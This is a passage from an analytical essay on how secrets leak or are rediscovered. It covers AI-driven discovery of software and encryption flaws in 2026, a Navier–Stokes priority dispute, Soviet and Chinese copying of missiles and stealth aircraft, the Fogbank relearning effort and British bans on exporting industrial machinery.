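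Both numbers have weaknesses. Herr and his colleagues first published a range of 15% to 20% a year from more than 4,300 flaws, as Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports. They lowered it after finding that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. Other errors make the count too low. People have little reason to report a flaw the maker has already fixed, so the count stops when the fix comes out, sometimes after only a week. Makers also fail to record duplicates. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but the software's records credit only one of them.

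Taken as yearly rates, 5.7% gives a flaw a 56% chance of staying secret for ten years, and 12.7% gives it a 26% chance. Even at the lower rate, only about one in 350 would stay secret for a century. Flaws that a government thinks worth keeping probably stay secret somewhat longer than Herr's figures suggest, because the hardest flaws to find go unreported until somebody finds them. The only direct check on this is very small. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of NSA tools that used five serious flaws, one of which outsiders had already found.

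### When everyone searches with the same tools

People did most of the searching for software flaws, with help from automatic testing, but by 2026 AI models were finding them in large numbers. In the first half of the year, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 published flaws whose finders had used AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws, but only 126 of them had led to entries in the public register.

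The evidence on duplicate reports comes mostly from the people who receive them. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" as different people found the same flaws with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw during the embargo, the period when developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Another participant in the discussion argued that developers should treat any flaw a model has found as already public.

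In the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) came closest to giving a rate of rediscovery, writing that developers of Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were seeing perhaps a third of valid security flaws reported more than once. One AI vendor disagreed in the same thread, saying it had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project without hearing that any was a duplicate.

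A third is well above the 12.7% of 2017, but the comparison exaggerates the change because Herr's figure covers mainly severe flaws. The reward company Bugcrowd told his team that 26% to 28% of its less severe ones were duplicates even then. Torvalds and Lang both describe a recent change, though, and the use of the same AI models is a plausible cause. Price's blindfolded apple-pickers reached at random, but people who put similar questions to the same model tend to find the same flaws, so duplicates can increase even if the number of searchers doesn't. A flaw that the model misses may be no more likely to be found than before, until a better model comes out.

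The duplication has not yet made these flaws noticeably more dangerous. Attackers had used 14 of VulnCheck's 1,061 flaws (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws people found without AI.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new results against encryption methods in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and said that neither affected any system in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses are objective secrets in Quist's sense, because they are in the mathematics and have always existed, so anyone who can do the same work can find them.

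VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been discussing the problem with the government since the summer. Google was also involved, but less so. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, three federal bodies first disclosed that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The existence of these weaknesses had been secret for some months. The details are still secret, but foreign researchers now know that there are weaknesses to look for.

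Officials had little choice but to reveal that much, because they wanted everyone to move quickly to newer encryption standards without the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Once the rest of the world has done the same, the secret will lose most of its value, although anyone who recorded old encrypted messages might still be able to read them.

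The secret may be hard to keep even for that long. If the two companies found the same weakness within a year of each other, the hazard from reinvention is at least about 1 a year. At that rate, the details have a 56% chance of staying secret from early December to the end of June 2027. If the companies found different weaknesses, the details of each could be safer. Their work is also a poor guide to how quickly a group with weaker models would find these weaknesses.

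*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, and mentioned officials' fear that China might steal the work. The companies announced no pause in their statement. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

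The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure and closer work with the security agencies. But she thought nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few companies. She also argued that people come to trust encryption because it survives open attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her in their statement, also had an interest in being allowed to continue the research.

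Her argument is strongest if foreign laboratories are close to making the same discoveries, because a pause would then delay defenders and keep little secret. If only a few American companies have models good enough, theft becomes the main danger, and a pause would leave less to steal. Which case applies depends on how far behind the foreign laboratories are, and the companies withheld the dates that would help outsiders judge.

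### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

Mathematicians usually publish their results, but many keep unfinished work private. In the autumn of 2026, an argument began over whether OpenAI had benefited from such work.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the most famous open problems in mathematics was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer had checked it.

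The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, so the company had received some of his prompts. OpenAI says these could not have influenced its model.

OpenAI could be right that it never saw the work and still have benefited from hearing about it. A rumour that two specialists thought a particular method promising might be enough to direct thousands of agents to it. Similar methods would not prove copying, because both groups could have read the same published mathematics.

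In older disputes, such as the one over the Soviet hydrogen bomb, historians could look for the steps by which somebody reached an idea. An 88-hour search may leave a detailed computer log, but the log would start after somebody had chosen what the agents should try. The important evidence would be why OpenAI's staff chose that approach and what they had heard by then. OpenAI holds much of that evidence and has an obvious interest in the answer. Diffie could accept GCHQ's claim more easily because the agency had dated internal reports and neither side accused the other of taking anything.

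On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a different theorem from OpenAI's, so their proof doesn't settle where OpenAI got its method.

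## Why stolen designs are hard to build: missiles and stealth aircraft

An engineer who steals the drawings of a jet engine may need ten years and a new factory to build it, and the engine may still fail. A state can therefore keep its lead in complicated machines even after a rival obtains its secrets.

Stolen designs are hard to build largely because the drawings leave out knowledge that the builders need. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so anyone can copy and send it. Tacit knowledge, such as a welder's sense that a seam is about to crack, is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People usually acquire it by working beside someone who already has it.

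### Quick copies

Germany first flew the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, successfully in October 1942. When the war ended, the United States took the missile's chief designer, Wernher von Braun, more than a hundred of his colleagues, and parts for about 100 rockets. The Soviet Union got the underground V-2 factory, and in October 1946 it moved German rocket engineers to Russia, whether or not they wanted to go. The Soviets launched V-2s built largely from German parts in 1947 and a copy built in their own factories in October 1948.

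Copying the V-2 took the Soviets about three years, even with complete rockets, drawings and some of the people who had made them. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer on the project, recalled that the Germans had used 86 grades and sizes of steel, and that in 1947 Soviet industry could match only 32. Most of the German rocket engineers had gone home by the end of 1953, and their Soviet colleagues went on to design much larger rockets without them.

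The Soviets copied the Sidewinder, a small American missile that steers towards the heat of an enemy aircraft, without help from American engineers. In September 1958 Taiwanese fighters fired Sidewinders at Chinese aircraft, and one missile reportedly lodged in its target without exploding. China passed it on to the Soviet Union after a delay and, according to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, without a small but essential part of the sensor. The Soviets still had a copy in service by 1961. This took them about three years, whereas the US Navy had spent about ten getting from the first idea to a working weapon. The Sidewinder was easier to copy because it had only a couple of dozen moving parts.

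A country that can copy a missile can't necessarily design the next one. China received Soviet R-2 missiles, enlarged descendants of the V-2, along with drawings and advisers. It flew its own copy in November 1960, three months after the advisers left. Chinese engineers then tried to build a longer-range missile. The first one crashed in March 1962, and they didn't have a working one until June 1964.

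Even a willing seller can't hand over everything a buyer needs to build a weapon. In 1975 the US Army chose to build Roland, a French and German anti-aircraft missile, expecting a finished design to save money. American engineers had the drawings and could telephone the people who had made them. The programme still ran late and over budget, and the Army got only 27 launch units.

Skilled people are not enough either if they lose their sponsor. After the war, Argentina hired Kurt Tank, who had designed one of Germany's best wartime fighters, to build a jet called the Pulqui II. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* describes how closely the project depended on President Juan Perón. When a coup removed him in 1955, Argentina lost its hopes of having its own jet fighter.

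### What export controls delayed

Governments that can't keep a design secret can still try to keep rivals from buying the parts and machines needed to make it. The spy ring of US Navy cryptographer John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers. But as Gilli and Gilli point out in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to cut them. The Soviets could not use what they had learned until the early 1980s, when they bought computer-controlled milling machines from a Japanese company, with controls from a Norwegian one, in breach of Western export rules.

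The main export control arrangement for missiles is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments announced in 1987. Its members agree to be very reluctant to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, or their main parts. The regime is voluntary and applies only to countries that join.

Its best-known success is the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together in the 1980s with help from European companies. The project collapsed around 1990 as the United States pressed the governments and the suppliers. The controls were not the only cause, because Argentina was also short of money and had a new president who wanted better relations with Washington.

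The controls did not stop North Korea from building and selling missiles. It obtained Soviet-made Scuds from Egypt around 1980 and was testing its own versions by 1984, three years before the control regime existed. It then sold missiles to Iran, and later a larger type to both Iran and Pakistan. North Korea had never accepted the rules and had no reason to obey them, and its customers no longer needed a Western supplier.

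India's experience suggests that export controls work best when they block the transfer of skill. In 1991 India agreed to buy liquid-hydrogen rocket engines from Russia, along with the technology for making them. Under American pressure, Russia withdrew the technology in 1993 and supplied only finished engines. Indian engineers could examine and fly these, but no rocket with an Indian-made hydrogen engine reached orbit until January 2014. India took two decades, while the Soviets needed three years to copy a Sidewinder. India's space budget was small, though, and the work might have taken a long time even with Russian help.

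### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

Stealth technology makes an aircraft hard to see on radar. The openly published theory behind it came from the Soviet Union, which did not build the aircraft.

A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. The size of the echo depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, which is the area of an ideal reflector that would send back the same signal. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The greatest distance R at which a given radar can detect an aircraft therefore follows

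R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving the distance at which radar can detect an aircraft means cutting the aircraft's radar cross-section to a sixteenth. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, explains that the American programme wanted to cut the distance by a factor of ten, which meant reducing the cross-section by a factor of ten thousand.

An aircraft's shape affects its visibility to radar more than any coating does. Physicists could already calculate how radar waves bounce off a flat plate, but their method was inaccurate near the edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, found a correction and published it in Moscow in 1962. Soviet officials allowed publication because they saw no military value in the work. The US Air Force, which routinely translated Soviet technical literature, produced an English version in 1971.

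Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secretive design group, the Skunk Works, later said that Denys Overholser, one of his engineers, came across the translation and realised that it would let a computer calculate the cross-section of a whole aircraft. Lockheed's program treated an aircraft as a collection of flat panels because the computers of the day could not handle curves, and this gave the F-117 its faceted look. Westwick also credits the rival team at Northrop, which he writes was especially quick to see the theory's importance.

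Soviet designers could read Ufimtsev's work for nine years before the translation appeared, but they would also have needed fast computers and automatic flight controls to keep a stealth aircraft's awkward shape in the air. The Soviet Union also relied heavily on its own radars and anti-aircraft missiles, so it probably had less reason than the United States to look for ways to evade such defences.

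| Part of the secret | In the United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of radar echoes from edges | Translated in 1971 | Published in Moscow in 1962 |
| The fact that a stealth programme existed | Began in 1974 | Soviets knew by 1975; public in 1980 |
| The existence of the F-117 | First flight in 1981 | Public in November 1988 |
| An F-117 to examine | In service from 1983 | Wreck in Serbia, March 1999 |
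| A stealth fighter of one's own | In service from 1983 | China in 2017, Russia in 2020 |

The United States first classified its stealth aircraft programme at the lowest level, then raised it to the highest in 1976. By then the Soviets had learned of it, and Westwick says they did so by reading American trade magazines. The CIA did not entirely mind this coverage, because journalists mixed facts with fantasy. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of a later stealth aircraft, the B-2 bomber, ranged from a millionth of a square metre to 5 square metres. The F-117 stayed hidden for seven years after its first flight, and even Britain heard of it only in late 1985.

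Serbian forces shot down an F-117 on 27 March 1999. In 2011 Davor Domazet-Lošo, a former chief of staff of the Croatian armed forces, said that Chinese agents had bought pieces of it from farmers in the area. Gilli and Gilli treat it as settled that China obtained the wreck. If it did, the design was already more than twenty years old. The pieces could have shown what the coating contained, but the F-117's flat panels were a result of the limits of 1970s computers and were not worth copying in a new fighter.

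China also bought help directly. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2's engine exhaust at Northrop, left the company in 1986. Between 2003 and 2005 he travelled to China and designed an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect, for which he received at least $110,000. An American court convicted him in 2010 and sentenced him to 32 years in prison. His case shows that a former employee can still be a risk some 17 years after leaving. But his expertise was in exhausts, so he could not have told anyone how to build the rest of a B-2.

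### Does complexity defeat imitation?

Chinese hackers took far more information than Gowadia could have memorized. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli report that the hackers copied some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also had foreign advisers, a great deal of money and perhaps the wreck of a stealth aircraft. Gilli and Gilli ask why it had still not caught up by 2019.

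They argue that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier already has an industry that can use the stolen knowledge and the knowledge itself is easy to transfer. Both conditions usually held for great powers around 1900, but they think rising complexity has since undermined both. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. That many components make about 45 billion possible pairs. In most pairs the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

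The tolerances are also much tighter. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low radar cross-section. Westwick quotes a Lockheed shop-floor manager who felt that the radar-absorbing materials had a metabolism, because their properties changed with temperature and humidity. Workers learn to handle such materials by trial and error, and they ruin many of them in the process.

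According to Gilli and Gilli, experience in civilian industry no longer lets a country build advanced weapons quickly. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to making a reliable aircraft engine within a year. Today, shipyard workers need six to eight years of practice to approach their best productivity. The knowledge needed to build a weapon is also spread among many people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so any one defector could supply only a small fraction of what a copier needs.

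Software also matters more than it used to. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that computers and artificial intelligence could assist the intuition of experienced engineers but not replace it. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that develop them, so this part of the argument is probably out of date. AI's progress weakens their argument about engines and coatings less.

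The evidence comes from two cases. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design and held back its own research on turbines. The two fleets had similar hit rates at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% for British shells and 2.3% for German ones. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017, with underpowered and unreliable engines. The engines of an earlier Chinese copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the original.

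Gilli and Gilli conclude that China saved little by imitating. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, the American fighter it most resembles. They put the saving at 14 to 20%, although their figures give 16 to 30%. Both aircraft took about twenty years to develop. But Lockheed had already built the F-117 when it started the F-22, while China's aircraft industry had designed little beyond versions of Soviet aircraft from the 1950s and 1960s. China therefore probably had a lot of help to develop the J-20 in the same time.

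The two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 had some of the world's best steelmakers and chemists, whereas China in the 1990s was a poor country. A better test would follow one country over time, and *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff, 2021) gives the dates for China.

| American aircraft | In service | Chinese equivalent | In service | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
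| F-16 | 1979 | J-10 | 2006 | 27 years |
| F-22 | 2005 | J-20 | 2017 | 12 years |

The F-22 is much more complicated than the F-16, but the lead time fell by more than half. This suggests that a growing industry can catch up faster even as aircraft become more complex. It doesn't refute Gilli and Gilli, because China's industry improved so much between the two aircraft. The 12-year figure may be slightly too low, since CSIS's *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?* reported that the J-20 was unlikely to be fully operational until 2018 or 2019. The gap could be longer still if the J-20 doesn't match the F-22's performance.

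Japan is better evidence that advanced weapons are hard to copy. It was rich, excelled at electronics and had worked with American weapons makers for decades. Yet the F-2 fighter it based on the F-16 was no better than a late-model F-16 and cost at least twice as much to make.

The political scientist Robert Farley explained the Chinese delay differently in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argued that governments impose export controls because they think technical barriers alone are too low to stop imitation, and that these controls and patent law probably kept China from buying much of the equipment it needed. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth. That doesn't really answer Farley, since Western governments also restricted the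 sale of fighter engines to China. Complexity and export controls reinforce each other, because governments can withhold more when a machine needs more specialised parts.

Gilli and Gilli were arguing partly against Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, who had written that copying a specific technology is not difficult and had warned that military technology could become "lootable" as more of it came from commercial firms. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the original article. Much of the disagreement depends on the type of weapon. A small drone made from commercial parts is closer to a Sidewinder than to an F-22 in how hard it is to build, and Gilli and Gilli accept that some of the missiles China might use against American forces are fairly cheap and simple.

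China's aircraft have improved since that exchange. China displayed J-20s with Chinese engines in 2021. In December 2024 observers photographed two new tailless prototypes in flight, and in September 2025 China released film of a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier by electromagnetic catapult. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) said that China might have as many as 300 J-20s, but expressed doubt that they were truly stealthy. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s before ending production, though it and its allies have received more than a thousand F-35s.

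Photographs aren't enough to determine how stealthy the Chinese aircraft are, and for some purposes these aircraft don't need to be as stealthy as the American ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a J-20 has 100 times the radar cross-section of an F-22. A given radar would then detect the J-20 from about three times as far away, a serious disadvantage in a fight between the two. But the J-20 might still get close enough to attack the tanker aircraft that American fighters depend on.

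The newer aircraft weaken the prediction that the American lead would last for many decades, but they do less to weaken Gilli and Gilli's explanation of why it lasted as long as it did. Gilli and Gilli had said that a rival would first have to become a leading aircraft maker itself, and China largely did so over about thirty years.

### How much skill can a country lose?

Because tacit knowledge can't be fully written down, its owner can lose it even if no rival can steal it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if nuclear weapons designers stop designing and train no successors, their skill will die with them. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it. In an important but limited sense, nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented, which people often say is impossible.

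They relied on the history of nuclear weapons and on what designers remembered. In The Independent they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. If written knowledge were all that mattered, later countries should have been much faster. Even with Los Alamos veterans, Britain needed nearly six years after deciding in January 1947 to build a bomb, about twice as long as the US Army's wartime project. Britain's smaller budget may explain the delay just as well as missing skill, however.

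The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible design. But the design was only on paper, and most of the skill MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind comes from building and testing. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a new nuclear state needs, and a country could lose those institutions too.

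The United States accidentally tested uninvention on a small scale when it lost most of its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot facility. In 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began planning to refurbish the warheads, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experts had retired or left. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, describes what happened next.

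The NNSA gave itself two years to relearn the process in a new plant, which was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank and started an emergency effort called Code Blue, which missed the deadline. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year behind schedule. Scientists at Los Alamos later found that Fogbank needed an impurity to work properly. The original process had left it in the material, but the modern process removed too much of it. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors to keep it.

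GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. Gilli and Gilli give larger figures for the recovery, ten years and more than $90 million, and present the case as proof that even an inventor can struggle to copy its own work.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to newspaper claims that the delay proved a loss of expertise, and blamed bad management. GAO's account supports both views. The agency running the programme had lost the knowledge, which made Fogbank one of the riskiest parts of the work. But it had foreseen the problem in 2000, then let the plant fall behind schedule and cut short the trials at the pilot facility. GAO noted that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the delay of the whole programme.

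Once the plant was open, the NNSA needed about two and a half years to deliver a warhead, only slightly longer than the two it had allowed for relearning. It knew that Fogbank worked, and it had old warheads to take apart, a pilot plant and a few records. Inventors have none of these advantages, which is why relearning is usually faster than inventing, even after the experts have gone. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force studied restarting it and found something similar. It estimated the restart cost at about $10 billion. Gilli and Gilli stress how high this figure was, but it was only a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft, and some of it would have paid for new tools and suppliers rather than for recovering lost knowledge.

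A government that wanted the skill to stay lost would have to remove these aids as well. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the fading of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what people think the weapons are for. Losing the skill would also take a generation, because a designer who was 30 when the work stopped could still be teaching others forty years later.

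## How industrial processes leak

Commercial secrets usually reach competitors much sooner than military ones reach enemies. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly commercial secrets spread, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its existence.

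If an industrial process stays secret for one year on average, its hazard rate is about 1 a year, five times what the Defense Science Board guessed for tightly controlled military information. At that rate, a secret has about a 5% chance of lasting three years. Competitors will also probably know about a three-year project by the time it is half finished.

These are averages for ordinary commercial projects, and firms can't always tell when a rival learned something. A company that depends on a single process will probably guard it much better than the typical firm in the survey guards its latest product.

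Much of the leakage involves no crime. Engineers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies and give papers at conferences. A firm that sells machinery to one factory usually wants to sell it to other factories too. Customers need to know a product's properties before they buy it, and patents describe inventions publicly.

A process is generally easier to hide than a product. Anyone can buy a product and take it apart, but it may reveal little about the temperatures, the order of the steps or the methods that failed. This helped protect porcelain, silk and some family recipes for far longer than a year. Firms also have more reason to patent products and keep processes secret, because they can examine a rival's product for signs of copying but can't easily see inside its factory. Processes leak mainly through people. For example, Bicron could not see from Harshaw's 17-inch crystals how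 to grow them, but it had former Harshaw employees.

### From knowing to making

A competitor who knows how a new product works still has to design a version of it, build a plant and get the plant running. In 1981 Mansfield and two colleagues compared the cost and time needed to develop 48 new products with the cost and time needed to imitate them. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long. At that rate, if the first firm took five years to develop a product, a rival who learned everything about it on the day it went on sale would still need about three and a half years to copy it.

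Even published knowledge takes years to show up in other firms' work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured this delay by how long firms took to cite each other's results. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. It was shorter in industries whose firms did a lot of research, presumably because their staff could understand and use what others had found.

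American ironmakers waited much longer to change their methods. British furnaces had largely switched from charcoal to coke, a fuel made from coal, by the end of the eighteenth century. According to Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, American producers understood the advantages of coke but kept using charcoal into the 1830s because they had no cheap supply of suitable coal. A canal gave them access to Pennsylvania's hard coal, but this coal was chemically different from the kind used in Britain. They solved the problem only in the early 1840s, after a local company hired a Welsh ironmaker who knew a newer method.

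Over the twentieth century, competitors began to follow new products much sooner. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between the first commercial sale of 46 major products and the arrival of competitors. That time averaged almost 33 years at the start of the century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to easier movement of knowledge and skills between firms, helped by growing markets.

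Secrecy is only one cause of these delays. A patent can keep competitors out even when everybody knows how a product works, and a firm may wait to see whether a product sells before making its own. Each average is also based on few cases, because the sample has only 46 products spread over a century, but a tenfold fall is hard to explain by chance. Complicated weapons still took longer to copy. China, for example, put its J-20 fighter into service 12 years after the American F-22.

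### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

Britain spent more than a century trying to stop its industrial knowledge from leaving the country. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, born near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades, collecting English tools and samples and persuading skilled workers to move to France. John Kay, who had invented the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving, was among those who went. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes how governments, from France before its revolution to Japan in the late nineteenth century, smuggled plans and machines and hired British engineers.

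In 1718, Parliament passed its main law against recruiting skilled workers. Anyone who persuaded a British artisan to practise a trade abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A later act raised the penalty to £500 per artisan and a year in prison, and doubled it for a second offence. Artisans already working abroad had six months to return after an official warning. If they stayed, they forfeited their land and goods in Britain, could no longer inherit there and lost the protection of the Crown. The government printed these penalties in its official newspaper, The Gazette, to inform people who might not know about them.

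Parliament also banned the export of tools, first for a few trades and eventually for most of the important ones. According to a later notice in The Gazette, Acts passed under George III extended the penalties to machinery for the cotton, iron and steel industries, and to models and plans of such machinery. Customs officers who knowingly let tools through lost their jobs, and informers could claim half the fines.

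*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) examines the policy from 1780 to its end in 1843, using the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement. It concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and "incapable of enforcement", despite the officials' ingenuity. When Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, reached Boston with his tools, American customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England. He replied with a line from a satirical poem, to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so that they could write it down.

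Smugglers moved heavy machines as well as hand tools. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an undated blog post about Jeremy's article, says they loaded machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Britain knew little about what happened to its machines and workers abroad. The main exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his own reports to a British ship so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

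Samuel Slater memorised the details of the water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769, and took them to America. He had trained in a water-powered spinning mill in Derbyshire, and in 1789, aged 21, he left England disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. The National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City* describes the bounties Americans were offering for such technology. That December Slater wrote to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island businessman who wanted someone to manage cotton spinning. Housman quotes the letter in *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*. Slater and Brown's mill started up in December 1790.

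Brown had tried and failed to build a working mill before Slater arrived. Other Americans already had models of Arkwright's machine. Rosenbloom recounts that British customs officials foiled the American Tench Coxe's 1787 attempt to get the plans out, but Coxe obtained models by another route within a year. Slater's experience therefore seems to have been worth more than the models. But Harvard Magazine's *Historic Threads* points out that he also relied on Pawtucket's skilled machinists and woodworkers, including the inventor David Wilkinson.

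Rosenbloom judges the British bans largely ineffective because most new technologies were in use overseas within about a decade. He takes dates for five machines on the European continent from notes by the economic historian Gregory Clark. The last column of the table below compares these dates with those of the export laws.

| Machine | First used on the continent | Delay after Britain | Had Parliament banned its export by then? |
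|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen steam engine | 1721 | 9 years | No |
| Spinning jenny | 1772 | 4 years | No, cotton machinery only from 1774 |
| Watt steam engine | 1778 | 3 years | No |
| Water frame | 1779 | 10 years | Yes |
| Spinning mule | 1799 | 20 years | Yes |

Three machines took three to nine years to cross the Channel, all before an export ban, while the two that crossed during a ban took ten and twenty years. This is slight evidence that the bans caused some delay, but five machines are too few to be sure. War with France in the 1790s may also have delayed the mule, and the law against recruiting artisans was in force throughout.

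Britain kept its lead in cotton long after the Americans had British machines. In 1800 the United States had about 2,000 working cotton spindles, while Britain had 3.3 million. British manufacturers had cheaper labour and capital, and their large scale lowered their costs further, so they could undercut American mills even after shipping cloth across the Atlantic. American manufacturers expanded quickly only after December 1807, when Congress banned trade with Britain and France, removing their main competitors. By about 1810 they had 61 mills and more than 31,000 spindles.

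British politicians noticed that machines were only part of their country's advantage. A parliamentary committee, whose findings the mathematician Charles Babbage reproduced in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, thought that foreigners lacked the skilled workers, enterprise and capital to threaten Britain's main industries. Its witnesses had discussed whether the French would be dangerous competitors even with equally good and cheap machines. In the chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery*, Babbage complained that the export ban sacrificed machine makers for the supposed benefit of machine users. He also thought its supporters relied too much on keeping knowledge of new inventions at home and expected too little from future improvements.

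Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but restricted machinery exports until 1843. During those nineteen years, an engineer could legally go to France and build a machine there that was illegal to export from Britain.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

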